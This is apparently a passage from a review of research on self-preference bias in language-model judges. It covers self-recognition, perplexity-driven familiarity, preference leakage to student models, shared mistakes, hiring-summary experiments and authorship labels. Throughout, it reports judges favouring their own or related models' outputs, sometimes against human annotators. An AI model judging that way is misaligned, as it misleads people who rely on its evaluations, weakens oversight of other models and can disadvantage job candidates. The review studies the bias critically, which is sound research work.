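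As GPT-3.5 got better at recognising its own summaries, its preference for them grew by almost the same amount. On XSUM, its recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90 and its preference score from 0.58 to 0.90. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the two scores for all their fine-tuned models, the points lay close to a straight line.

Self-recognition and self-preference also correlate across individual pairs of summaries. On XSUM, before any fine-tuning, the Kendall's tau correlation between GPT-3.5's confidence that a summary was its own and its preference for that summary was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two measures rank the pairs identically. In a self-judging loop, a judge that rates texts higher when they seem more like its own would favour the most characteristic candidates, even though it wrote them all.

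### From a straight line to a cause

The argument that self-recognition causes self-preference has four premises. The first is that fine-tuning changes how well a model recognises its own text, and the second is that the model's preference for that text changes along with recognition. The third is that the quality of the text does not cause the recognition. The fourth is that no side effect of fine-tuning explains both changes.

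The first two premises hold for GPT-3.5. To test the third, Panickssery and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries, which they would have good reason to prefer. Some fine-tuned models had stopped writing usable summaries and produced only the characters "1" and "2". For the rest, judges comparing the new summaries with the original model's gave the new ones an average preference score of 0.46, slightly below the neutral 0.5.

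This shows that the summaries did not improve, but it addresses only a narrow version of reverse causation. The description of the test set suggests that the fine-tuned models judged summaries written before fine-tuning, so the quality of their new summaries would hardly matter. More seriously, a model asked which summary it wrote may simply pick the one it thinks is better. Recognition scores would then partly measure preference, and comparing old summaries with new ones would not reveal this.

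For the fourth premise, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on tasks unrelated to authorship: picking the longer summary, picking the one with more vowels, picking the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 fine-tuned and tested on CNN/DailyMail. Each score is the average probability the model gave its own summary.

| Fine-tuning task | Recognition | Preference |
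|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| More vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| More readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Always "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Models trained on other tasks show the same linear relation between self-recognition and self-preference as models trained for recognition. Panickssery and colleagues take this as support for the claim that recognition causes the preference. But training GPT-3.5 to compare lengths lowered both scores from near 0.5 to below 0.2, even though it taught the model nothing about who wrote each text.

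A simpler explanation is that the model kept doing what it had learned, whatever the question. The prompts for all these tasks show an article and two summaries and ask for "1" or "2", and only the question differs. If GPT-3.5's own summaries were usually the shorter ones, a model trained to pick the longer summary would usually pick the other summary, both when asked which one it wrote and when asked which is better. A model trained to pick its own summary would also pick it when asked which it prefers. The two scores would then match almost exactly, as they do in every fine-tuned row of the table, even if recognition does not cause preference in a model without such training.

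Greater confidence could also have raised both self-recognition and self-preference. Fine-tuning made the models' probabilities more extreme, which alone would raise both scores for a model that already leaned slightly towards its own text on both questions. This could explain part of the rise on XSUM, but not the change on CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-3.5 leaned slightly against its own summaries before fine-tuning and strongly towards them afterwards.

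Panickssery and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model recognises its text by its length, then length is part of how recognition works, so the causal claim still stands if training a model on length changes its self-recognition and self-preference together. This is fair, but it makes the control tasks weak evidence for the claim, since a result like the one for length is consistent with both the claim and the objection.

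"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" acknowledges that the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference does not prove causation, and that proof would need tools for examining a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. The paper also reports an experiment that changed the labels telling the judge who wrote each summary. This tests how a judge responds to a stated author, not whether it can identify one.

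They also did not control for the quality of the summaries. Their indirect evidence of undeserved preference was that, when two models each compared its own summaries with the other's, the scores they gave themselves added up to more than 1. The total would be exactly 1 if both models judged by the same standards, but it would exceed 1 if their standards differed and each wrote to suit its own, even if neither recognised its own text. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summarisation task with their control, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 showed any excess preference for its own summaries, so these models may have had no bias for recognition to explain.

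### Which text is mine, or which is best?

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that models decide which text is theirs by judging quality. The test was based on security questions, such as the name of a childhood pet, which only the right person should be able to answer. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, each wrote questions whose answers should help them identify themselves. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Finally, each model had to pick its own answer to a question from a set of two, three or five.

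The researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, and varied the order of the answers. Each model gave more than 45,000 verdicts. Some models picked out their own answers over 90% of the time on particular questions, but none did so consistently. Models were no better at recognising their own answers when they had written the question than when another model had.

Models generally identified the stronger model's answer as their own, even when they hadn't written it. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 could tell the two answers apart but usually attributed the wrong one to itself. The pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues instead asked which answer the models preferred.

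The study suggests that training on preferences produces this result. Such training repeatedly shows a model alternative answers and rewards it for favouring the better one, so the model may come to treat "mine" as meaning "the best". However, the study had no objective measure of answer quality and inferred it from how closely the models' ranking resembled public leaderboards.

Some of the results from Panickssery and colleagues could be explained by models choosing the better summary instead of recognising their own. Llama 2 failed to distinguish its summaries from those of stronger models, and all three models easily rejected human summaries, which they also preferred least. Quality does not explain everything, though. If GPT-4 had been choosing the better summary, it should have found Llama 2's summaries easier to reject than GPT-3.5's, but in the paired test it did not.

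Surface habits also helped models recognise their own text. With answers limited to 100 words, Llama 3 70B picked out its own in 67% of cases when they went straight to the point, 80% when they began with a preamble and 88% when they contained a refusal. It tended to open by complimenting the user or expressing excitement about the prompt. Such an opening is a real clue to the author, but a developer could remove it by editing one sentence.

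### Recognising an assistant's style

A model might also be able to tell machine text from human text but not its own text from another model's. Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (not Arjun Panickssery, who led the summarisation study) tested this in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), using the chat version of Llama 3 8B. The model wrote summaries for three datasets and continued passages from a fourth, then tried to pick out its own texts from those of humans and other models.

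At first the model was good at telling its own text from both human text and other models' text. But its texts were often longer than the others, and it was using length as a clue. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model lost most of its ability to tell its own text from other models'. It could still tell its own text from human text, though usually less well than before.

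The chat model could also recognise its own text better than chance on most datasets when it saw one text at a time. Its accuracy was 66% on the continued passages, 61% on XSUM and 57% on CNN/DailyMail. On the remaining dataset it scored 52%, which was not significantly different from chance. The base model, which had not been trained to act as a chat assistant, scored between 48% and 51%. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned what its own writing is like during that training. They also checked whether the model was relying on perplexity, a rival explanation for the preference itself, and found only weak and inconsistent correlations.

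The researchers then examined the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a text. They compared the activations for texts the model correctly labelled as its own with those for texts it correctly labelled as someone else's. The average difference gave them a direction, or vector. Adding this vector to the activations made the model label almost any text as its own, and subtracting it made the model label almost any text as someone else's. Removing the direction altogether cut the share of texts it labelled as its own from about 50% to under 30%, whoever had written them.

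When they applied the vector only to the text being judged, and not at the point where the model produces its answer, the model still changed its answer about who wrote the text. So the vector affects how the model reads a text as well as which answer it prints. But the texts that matched the vector most strongly were cheerful and conversational, and those that matched it least were unpleasant or technically complex. This suggests the vector could represent "the kind of thing an assistant writes" at least as plausibly as "what I write". The first reading would also explain why the model had trouble with text from other assistants.

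If recognition works this way, it poorly explains why a judge favours its own answers over those of similar assistants, which is what most of the controlled studies measure. It could still matter when a judge compares model text with human text.

### Newer models and weak signals

In 2025 researchers still disagreed about whether models can recognise their own text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), a paper on improving self-recognition, treats the earlier positive results as showing that they can. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, in *Know Thyself?* (2025), consider those results barely better than chance. Their team at the University of Chicago tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.

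Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, ranging from stories to technical explanations. Each model was then asked to pick the author of every text from a list of the ten. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Six of the ten models never named themselves.

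When asked whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, both below the 90% they would have scored by always answering no. Telling them which ten candidates could have written the text made little difference.

The written reasoning of some models shows why the tests went badly. Several associated good writing with GPT, Claude and Gemini, much as the models in the study by Davidson and colleagues identified the best answers as their own. GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely", but the text was by Gemini, which used the phrase more than any other model. GPT-5 also ruled out its own name on the list, reasoning that no such model had been released. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, identified itself as Claude in half of the trials in which it was asked who it was.

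A model that doesn't know its own name can't pass a test that requires it to choose that name, even if its own style seems familiar. The yes-or-no test avoids this problem, but a model may say no out of caution. In one case GPT-5 reasoned that it should say no because it shouldn't claim authorship without certainty. Such a model would fail the test even if it consistently gave "no" a slightly lower probability when the text was its own. Ackerman and Panickssery could detect such a difference because they compared the probability of "yes" for the model's own text with that for another text. Bai and colleagues counted only the answers, so they would have missed it. They also acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim authorship, to avoid giving an impression of self-consciousness.

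Their results therefore rule out dependable recognition that the models can report, but do not rule out a faint signal. They go further and conclude that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference, and that familiar style is a more plausible cause. They argue partly that a model must recognise its own text before it can prefer it, but this is true only if "prefer" means preferring the text because it is the model's own. They also did not measure preference in the same ten models. The argument would be stronger if a model failed every recognition test, including tests that use probabilities, and still showed an excess preference for its own answers.

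Recognition may work differently when a model judges its own earlier turn in the same conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes distinguish text they intended to produce from text an experimenter put into their output, by checking it against their earlier internal activations. The paper suggests this as a possible mechanism for self-recognition. The mechanism does not readily extend to the usual experiments, because the judge reads a pasted answer in a new conversation and has no activations from writing it to check against.

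### Changing the preference from inside

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later applied the vector method to self-preference itself in *Breaking the Mirror*. They had Llama 3.1 8B compare its XSUM summaries with GPT-3.5's, and had a panel of Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the better summary in each pair. They discarded pairs on which the order of the summaries changed the verdict. By the panel's labels, the remaining pairs fell into three groups: those in which Llama wrongly picked its own summary, those in which it rightly picked its own, and those in which it rightly picked GPT-3.5's.

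They built vectors in two ways. The first method averaged the difference in activations between biased and unbiased verdicts. The second started from strongly biased verdicts and adjusted a vector step by step until it made the unwanted answer unlikely and the wanted one likely. Each method produced one vector from prompts that hid the authors and another from prompts that named them.

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified self-preferences, and the fourth reversed 23%. Telling the judge about the bias and asking it to be careful reversed none of them. DPO training on the panel's verdicts reversed 49%.

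But the three successful vectors also reversed between 47% and 93% of the justified self-preferences. The averaged vector from prompts that hid who wrote each output reversed 87% of them. If a judge had picked its own output wrongly in 20 pairs and rightly in 40, this vector would correct about 19 mistakes and introduce about 35 new ones.

The same vector changed only 23% of the verdicts in which Llama had rightly picked GPT-3.5's summary. It mostly switched Llama's choices from its own summary to GPT-3.5's, so it seems to have pushed Llama toward the other summary more than it corrected for bias. The adjusted vector from the same prompts reversed fewer justified self-preferences (47%), but it also reversed half of the correct verdicts for GPT-3.5. DPO was less effective against the bias, but it reversed only 11% of justified self-preferences and 8% of correct verdicts for GPT-3.5.

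Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions in the activations, or take a form that no single direction can capture. They also checked 283 of the panel's verdicts by hand. They agreed with 80.2% overall but with only 43.8% in the group labelled as biased, so many of the choices that the vectors "corrected" may have been reasonable.

These experiments show that altering a judge's activations can change how often it picks its own text, but not that recognition causes those choices. A vector built from preferences could represent a liking for certain wording, or simply the decision to pick one summary over the other. Ackerman and Panickssery changed what a model said about authorship, and Barzdukas and colleagues changed which summary a model chose, but neither study tested whether changing a model's judgement of authorship changes its choice. A more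 direct test would remove Ackerman and Panickssery's authorship vector while the model judges quality, and measure whether its excess preference for its own text falls.

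## Preference for familiar wording and for related models

A judge that can't recognise its own answers might still favour them because it finds their wording likely. A language model assigns a probability to every token of any text it reads, whoever wrote it, and perplexity turns those probabilities into a single number:

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n)

Here p1 to pn are the probabilities of the text's n tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives each token of "Paris is the capital of France" a probability of 0.5, and each token of "France has Paris for its capital", which states the same fact, a probability of 0.1. The perplexities are then 2 and 10, so the first sentence is more predictable to the model.

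A model writes by picking tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity to it. A judge that favors low-perplexity text would therefore overrate its own answers, along with those of other models or people who write similarly.

### Judges and human voters

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested this explanation on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and each judge had written some of the answers.

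Each judge's bias score is the rate at which it agreed with voters who preferred its own answer, minus the rate at which it agreed with voters who preferred the other answer. GPT-4's rates were 94.5% and 42.5%, so it scored 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. Three of the open models scored below zero.

The score is hard to interpret for a strong model because human votes are noisy. Suppose a model's answers are better in 95 of 100 pairs, and voters pick the wrong answer 10% of the time. They will prefer the rival's answer in 14 pairs and be mistaken in nine or ten of those. A perfect judge would agree with them in only about a third of the 14 pairs and get a bias score of about 0.67. GPT-4's position was similar, since voters preferred its answer in 88% of the pairs.

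The perplexity test covers only the six open models, because the probabilities needed to compute perplexity are not available for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For each pair of answers, Wataoka and colleagues calculated how much lower the judge's perplexity was for one answer than for the other. They grouped the pairs by this difference and compared how often the judge and the human voters picked the first answer in each group. The human votes control for quality. If clear answers are both better and more predictable, people will also tend to pick answers with lower perplexity, and a judge that chose only by quality would do so to the same degree.

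Four of the six judges (two versions of Vicuna, Koala and a Pythia model from the Open Assistant project) favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the human voters did. At the same difference in perplexity, these four picked their own text about as often as another model's. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which had written none of the answers, also responded to perplexity more strongly than the voters did.

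Wataoka and colleagues conclude that the essence of self-preference lies in perplexity, but their evidence is a correlation. For example, they did not hold length constant when they grouped answers by perplexity, and longer texts often have lower perplexity because the earlier tokens help to predict the later ones. A judge that favoured long answers could therefore produce much the same pattern. The Pythia model also showed no self-preference, even though its own answers had lower perplexity for it than other models' answers did, and it favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. A preference for familiar wording may contribute to self-preference, but something else must have offset it in Pythia.

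### Familiarity or unspoken recognition

A judge might also recognise its own text by its low perplexity. On the familiarity account, low perplexity leads directly to a high rating. On the recognition account, low perplexity leads the judge to represent the text internally as its own and therefore rate it highly, even if it answers that it did not write the text when asked. Both accounts predict that the judge will also favour low-perplexity text by other models. On the recognition account, this is because the judge sometimes misidentifies such text as its own.

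To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter would have to change familiarity without changing apparent authorship. They could train a judge on the letters of a human author with a distinctive style until it assigns new letters by that author as high a probability as its own text. They would then check that the judge still attributes the letters to someone else, and measure whether it rates them higher than before training. If it did, familiarity would be enough to cause a preference. The opposite test, suggested earlier, is to remove Ackerman and Panickssery's authorship vector, provided perplexity stays unchanged.

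### Models trained on the judge's text

A model trained on another model's answers picks up some of that model's style, so a judge that prefers familiar text should also favour "students" trained on its own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and Li and colleagues trained copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They used versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so that each student would learn this only from its teacher's answers. The teachers then judged their students against one another on two benchmarks of open-ended requests.

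The preference leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same pair of students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins, while Gemini gives that student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of the two, which is 50%. The score is the mean of this percentage and the equivalent percentage for Gemini and its student. Because both judges compare the same answers, a real difference in quality between the students affects both win rates.

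For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, respectively. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both kinds of student. This doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama judge fairly, because the score measures disagreement. If both favor the same style, they will agree about each other's students, and the score won't detect their shared preference.

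Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation of the teacher to the judge | Preference leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6 |
| A student of the judge, given the same prompts | 19.3 |
| A student of the judge, given new prompts | 22.3 |
| A close relative (judges GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9 |
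| A more distant relative (judges GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8 |

The preference hardly weakens when the judge's style passes through an intermediate model, but it is much weaker for related models that share only a developer and some training history. The lowest score may understate the preference for related models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges, and erratic judgments move every win rate towards 50%.

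The leakage score rose steadily with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. The training method mattered more. When the students learned through DPO, from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers, the score was only 5.2%. In that one round of training, students picked up much less of a judge's preferences from its choices than from its writing. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming.

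The judges' ability to recognize their students' text does not explain these results well. When Li and colleagues asked the three judges to identify that text, none did much better than chance. Llama chose correctly in only 29.8% of pairs, so it could apparently tell the texts apart but attributed the wrong one to its student. A small classifier trained for this task named the right student in 82.4% of cases, compared with about 33% for guessing among three. The teachers' influence was therefore clearly detectable in their students' text, and the judges may have responded to it without being able to report it.

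### Judges that read images

A similar pattern appears in models that read images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models each caption 4,500 photographs and score all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for reference and once without. They adjusted for how strict each judge was and how highly the whole group rated each model's captions. The remaining differences show whether a judge rated a particular model's captions higher than the other judges did.

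All 12 models rated their own captions above the group average, with or without the human references. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption, which described a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. With references, the self-preference scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, just below the maximum possible with 12 judges. These scores are relative to the spread of the judges' ratings, so they show how unusual a judge's view of its own captions is, not how much it raises their ratings. If the other 11 judges agree closely, a judge can get a high self-preference score by rating its own captions only slightly higher.

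The models' preference for their own outputs extended to related models. The four models built on Qwen gave one another 12 scores, nine of which were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reused one of LLaVA-1.5's components and some of its training data, and LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from captions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. Koyama and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, strongly favoured each other. They could not determine why, because the details of GPT-4o's training are secret.

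### Models that make the same mistakes

Related models also tend to get the same questions wrong, which can produce favouritism unrelated to wording. A judge that sticks to its own wrong answer will mark the same answer correct when a related model gives it, which may partly explain the MMLU results.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

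similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get half of a set of four-option questions right and their answers are independent, both will be right on 25% of the questions and they will pick the same wrong option on about 8%, so they will agree on about 33% by chance. If they instead agree on 60%, their agreement exceeds chance by 0.27 out of a possible 0.67, which gives a similarity of 0.4. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to every option instead of only their final choices.

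Nine judge models marked free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The similarity scores and each model's true accuracy came from the same questions in multiple-choice form. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, because good models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges and was still statistically significant for each. They also report that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models grow more capable. If so, choosing a judge from another developer will become less effective at avoiding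 shared mistakes.

This kind of favouritism would remain if someone reworded the answer without changing its substance, but a preference for familiar text should shrink. Researchers can therefore use rewording to tell the two apart.

### Rewriting the answers

Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the students' answers before they were judged. One version neutralised the style, one the formatting and one the wording, for example by replacing words with synonyms. Each was supposed to preserve the meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, neutralising the style lowered the preference leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, neutralising the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, which began at 18.8%, changing the style or formatting lowered the score to about 14.5%, but changing the wording barely affected it.

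Surface features therefore account for part of the preference, but at least half of it remained after each rewrite. One explanation is that Li and colleagues removed the features one at a time, so the judge could still rely on the others. The judge may also have responded to content, such as the points an answer includes or their order. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the rewriting raised perplexity for the judges, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from familiarity in the strict sense.

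In a second test, which had human labels, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers that included one from Vicuna or Alpaca, two early models trained partly on text from OpenAI's models. Its errors favoured these models by 17.8 percentage points. Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce this bias, which was then 18.7 points. The most effective remedy, estimating the bias on a separate set of examples and correcting the scores for it, lowered it to 7.3 points. This kind of correction works whatever the cause of the bias, but it needs examples for which the right verdict is known.

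### One candidate, two summaries

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) isolated wording in another way, by comparing two summaries of the same person. It used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. Nine models each read the résumés without their opening summaries and wrote new ones. A model acting as judge then saw its own summary and the human one, in random order, and chose the stronger candidate.

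After adjustment for length, tone and other measurable features of the text, the five largest models (excluding a smaller version of GPT-4o) favoured their own summaries over human ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o, at 82 points, would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, showed no bias towards its own summaries.

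The researchers also recruited 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries over the human ones, even when the annotators thought the human summary was better. The paper does not give a rate for these cases. When the models judged their own summaries against one another's, the researchers found no statistically significant self-preference using the human labels. The estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was 13%, but its confidence interval ran from −22% to 47%, so the sample was too small to determine whether there was self-preference.

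To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, each entered twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the judge. The judge picked four of the ten entries. The versions with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting.

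However, the facts were not quite the same in both versions. The models drew on the whole résumé, and in the published examples they included degrees, languages and customer satisfaction ratings that the human summary had left out. The judge saw only the summaries, so these details were a good reason to rate the candidate in the model's version higher. This probably inflates both the bias figures and the shortlisting advantage.

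A further experiment largely controls for differences in content by having the models polish the human summary under instructions to add and remove nothing. The regression results imply that GPT-4o's bias falls from 82% to about 49%, DeepSeek-V3's from 72% to 64%, and Llama's from 79% to 69%. A substantial preference remains even when the claims are supposed to be the same, although the polished summary may also read better.

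When GPT-4o compared its polished summaries with those by Llama or DeepSeek-V3, it favoured the other model's in both cases, so its preference was not for its own wording in particular. It seems to have preferred machine-polished text to human text, which agrees with the earlier evidence that models can recognise an assistant's style more easily than their own. The study did not include the comparison needed to confirm this, between a human summary and one by another model. If judges favour assistant-like writing in general, almost any chatbot will help a job applicant, who does not need to guess which one the employer uses.

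### Votes by several judges

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* tests two remedies. Telling the judge to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the résumé reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama's from 79% to 30%. The second remedy, a majority vote, reduced GPT-4o's bias to 30%. The other two voters were the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, chosen because they showed little self-preference.

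Most of that improvement could come from adding noise. If the two small models had each chosen at random, they would have outvoted GPT-4o in a quarter of all cases, whether its choice was good or bad. That alone would cut the bias in half, from 82% to 41%. A vote that is less biased only because it is more random is no better as a judge, and the paper does not report whether the vote agreed with the human annotators more often than GPT-4o did.

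Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of five image-reading models into a panel, with weights fitted to human ratings. The panel reduced favouritism towards single models with little loss of accuracy. Its favouritism towards InternVL2.5-8B was 0.34, compared with 3.03 when that model judged itself without references. Some of this drop is automatic, because the bias score measures distance from the average judge and a panel is itself a kind of average. The panel agreed with human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o alone did on one dataset (56.4 against 56.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect) and slightly worse on another (59.0 against 61.5).

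Voting cannot remove a preference that all the voters share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a possible example. Contreras asked 25 models to describe their own habits in a questionnaire, then had 151 people and a panel of three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate samples of their behaviour. No model on the panel rated models from its own developer.

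The models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the panel's ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings on a trait Contreras calls responsiveness, which is roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. The correlation with the panel's ratings remained after controlling for length and formatting. The models may share an idea of a good assistant that people don't. Contreras treats the result as suggestive because it comes from one trait out of five and the difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04), with no correction for multiple tests. He also did not test whether judges favour related models.

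## What changes when a judge is told that a text is its own

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody told the judge who had written a text, so any favouritism had to come from the text's wording, its content or the judge's recognition of it. An experimenter can instead name the author in the prompt, truthfully or not. A judge that gives the same text a higher mark when the prompt says the judge wrote it is responding to attribution. It can do this without recognising the text or finding its wording familiar.

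Outside experiments, models are also told that a text is their own, for example when a developer asks a model to improve a draft and mentions that the model wrote it.

### Judging choices instead of prose

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections of sentences that none of them had written, so that a model's own wording could not affect the scores. The selections came from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose the 20 sentences they considered most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times. No model wrote the story. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the elements depend on one another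 for their meaning) and "tellability" (whether the story would have a point).

The models still differed in what they tended to select. A simple classifier, which compared each selection with the five most similar ones, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. A judge could therefore have favoured selections like its own even without any wording to judge by.

In the first experiment the judges did not know who had made each selection. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and the smaller of two Qwen models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored its own 0.90 points lower. These gaps say little about bias, because nearly every judge liked Kimi's selections. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a model of this form, leaving out random error:

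score = average + judge's leniency + selector's quality + selection's quality + b × own

The variable "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b measures how many points a judge adds to its own selections, after accounting for its general leniency and the quality of the selections. With all ten judges, b was +0.181 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.23. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it was +0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

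### Should the two judges count?

Chae and colleagues dropped these two judges because their scores hardly varied. On every dimension, at least 81% of each judge's ratings fell on two adjacent numbers. But the paper introduces this test with the results rather than in the method description, and excluding the judges makes a clear effect disappear. That looks odd at first, because neither judge had much of a raw gap. Llama scored its own selections 0.04 points higher than the others, and Mistral scored its own 0.08 points lower.

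The formula is a likely explanation. Suppose the other judges score Mistral's selections a point below average. A fair judge would do the same, but Mistral gives almost everything about a 6, so its scores for its own selections are about a point higher than the formula predicts. The formula counts that point as self-preference, although Mistral has only failed to tell good selections from bad ones. Mistral's selections may well have been weak, since they overlapped from run to run only slightly more than random ones would. If so, there is a good case for dropping the two judges.

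However, the remaining eight judges also differ in how widely they spread their scores, and the formula assumes that they don't. A second analysis keeps all ten judges and lets b vary between them. The average stays at +0.181, but the interval widens to between −0.08 and 0.44, and b has a standard deviation of 0.41 across judges. This result is a safer basis for a conclusion than the near-zero figure. It shows no reliable tendency shared by language models in general, but particular judges may still overrate or underrate their own selections by several tenths of a point.

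Chae and colleagues also treat the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But that explanation, as Wataoka and colleagues tested it, is about how probable a text's wording is. In this experiment, all the sentences came from the same pool, in shuffled order, and nobody measured their perplexity. The experiment removes familiar wording as a possible cause, so it can't show how much such wording matters when judges read ordinary prose.

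### One selection, two labels

The second experiment added labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost the same in the blind test, within 0.25 points overall and 1 point on each dimension. The judge then scored the selections one at a time, each three times under a sentence calling it "your own selection" and three times under a sentence attributing it to "another language model".

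Half of the labels were therefore false. Pairing each label with each real source separates the effect of the label from the effect of the source, as the average scores show.

| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

With the real source held constant, the label changes the score by about 0.43 points (across a row). The effect of the real source (down a column) is close to zero, as expected, because the pairs had nearly equal blind scores. The label mattered as much when it was false as when it was true. A judge that recognised its own selections might have discounted the false labels, but there is no sign that any did.

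All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label. The first experiment's result depended on whether Llama and Mistral were excluded, but excluding them makes little difference here, with a label effect of 0.47 points without them. The effect was largest for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53) and smaller for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29).

Compared with the blind scores, six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised them, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, which suggests that adding any sentence about the author can shift a judge's scores. The difference between the labels is therefore more certain than how much of it is a reward for the "own" label and how much is a penalty for the other.

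Part of the 0.43 points could be a penalty for machine-made work, because the label "another language model" explicitly mentions a machine, unlike "your own selection". Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges gave more credit to text with a human or expert label than to text with a language-model label. A third label, such as "a colleague's selection", would help to separate any such penalty from self-preference.

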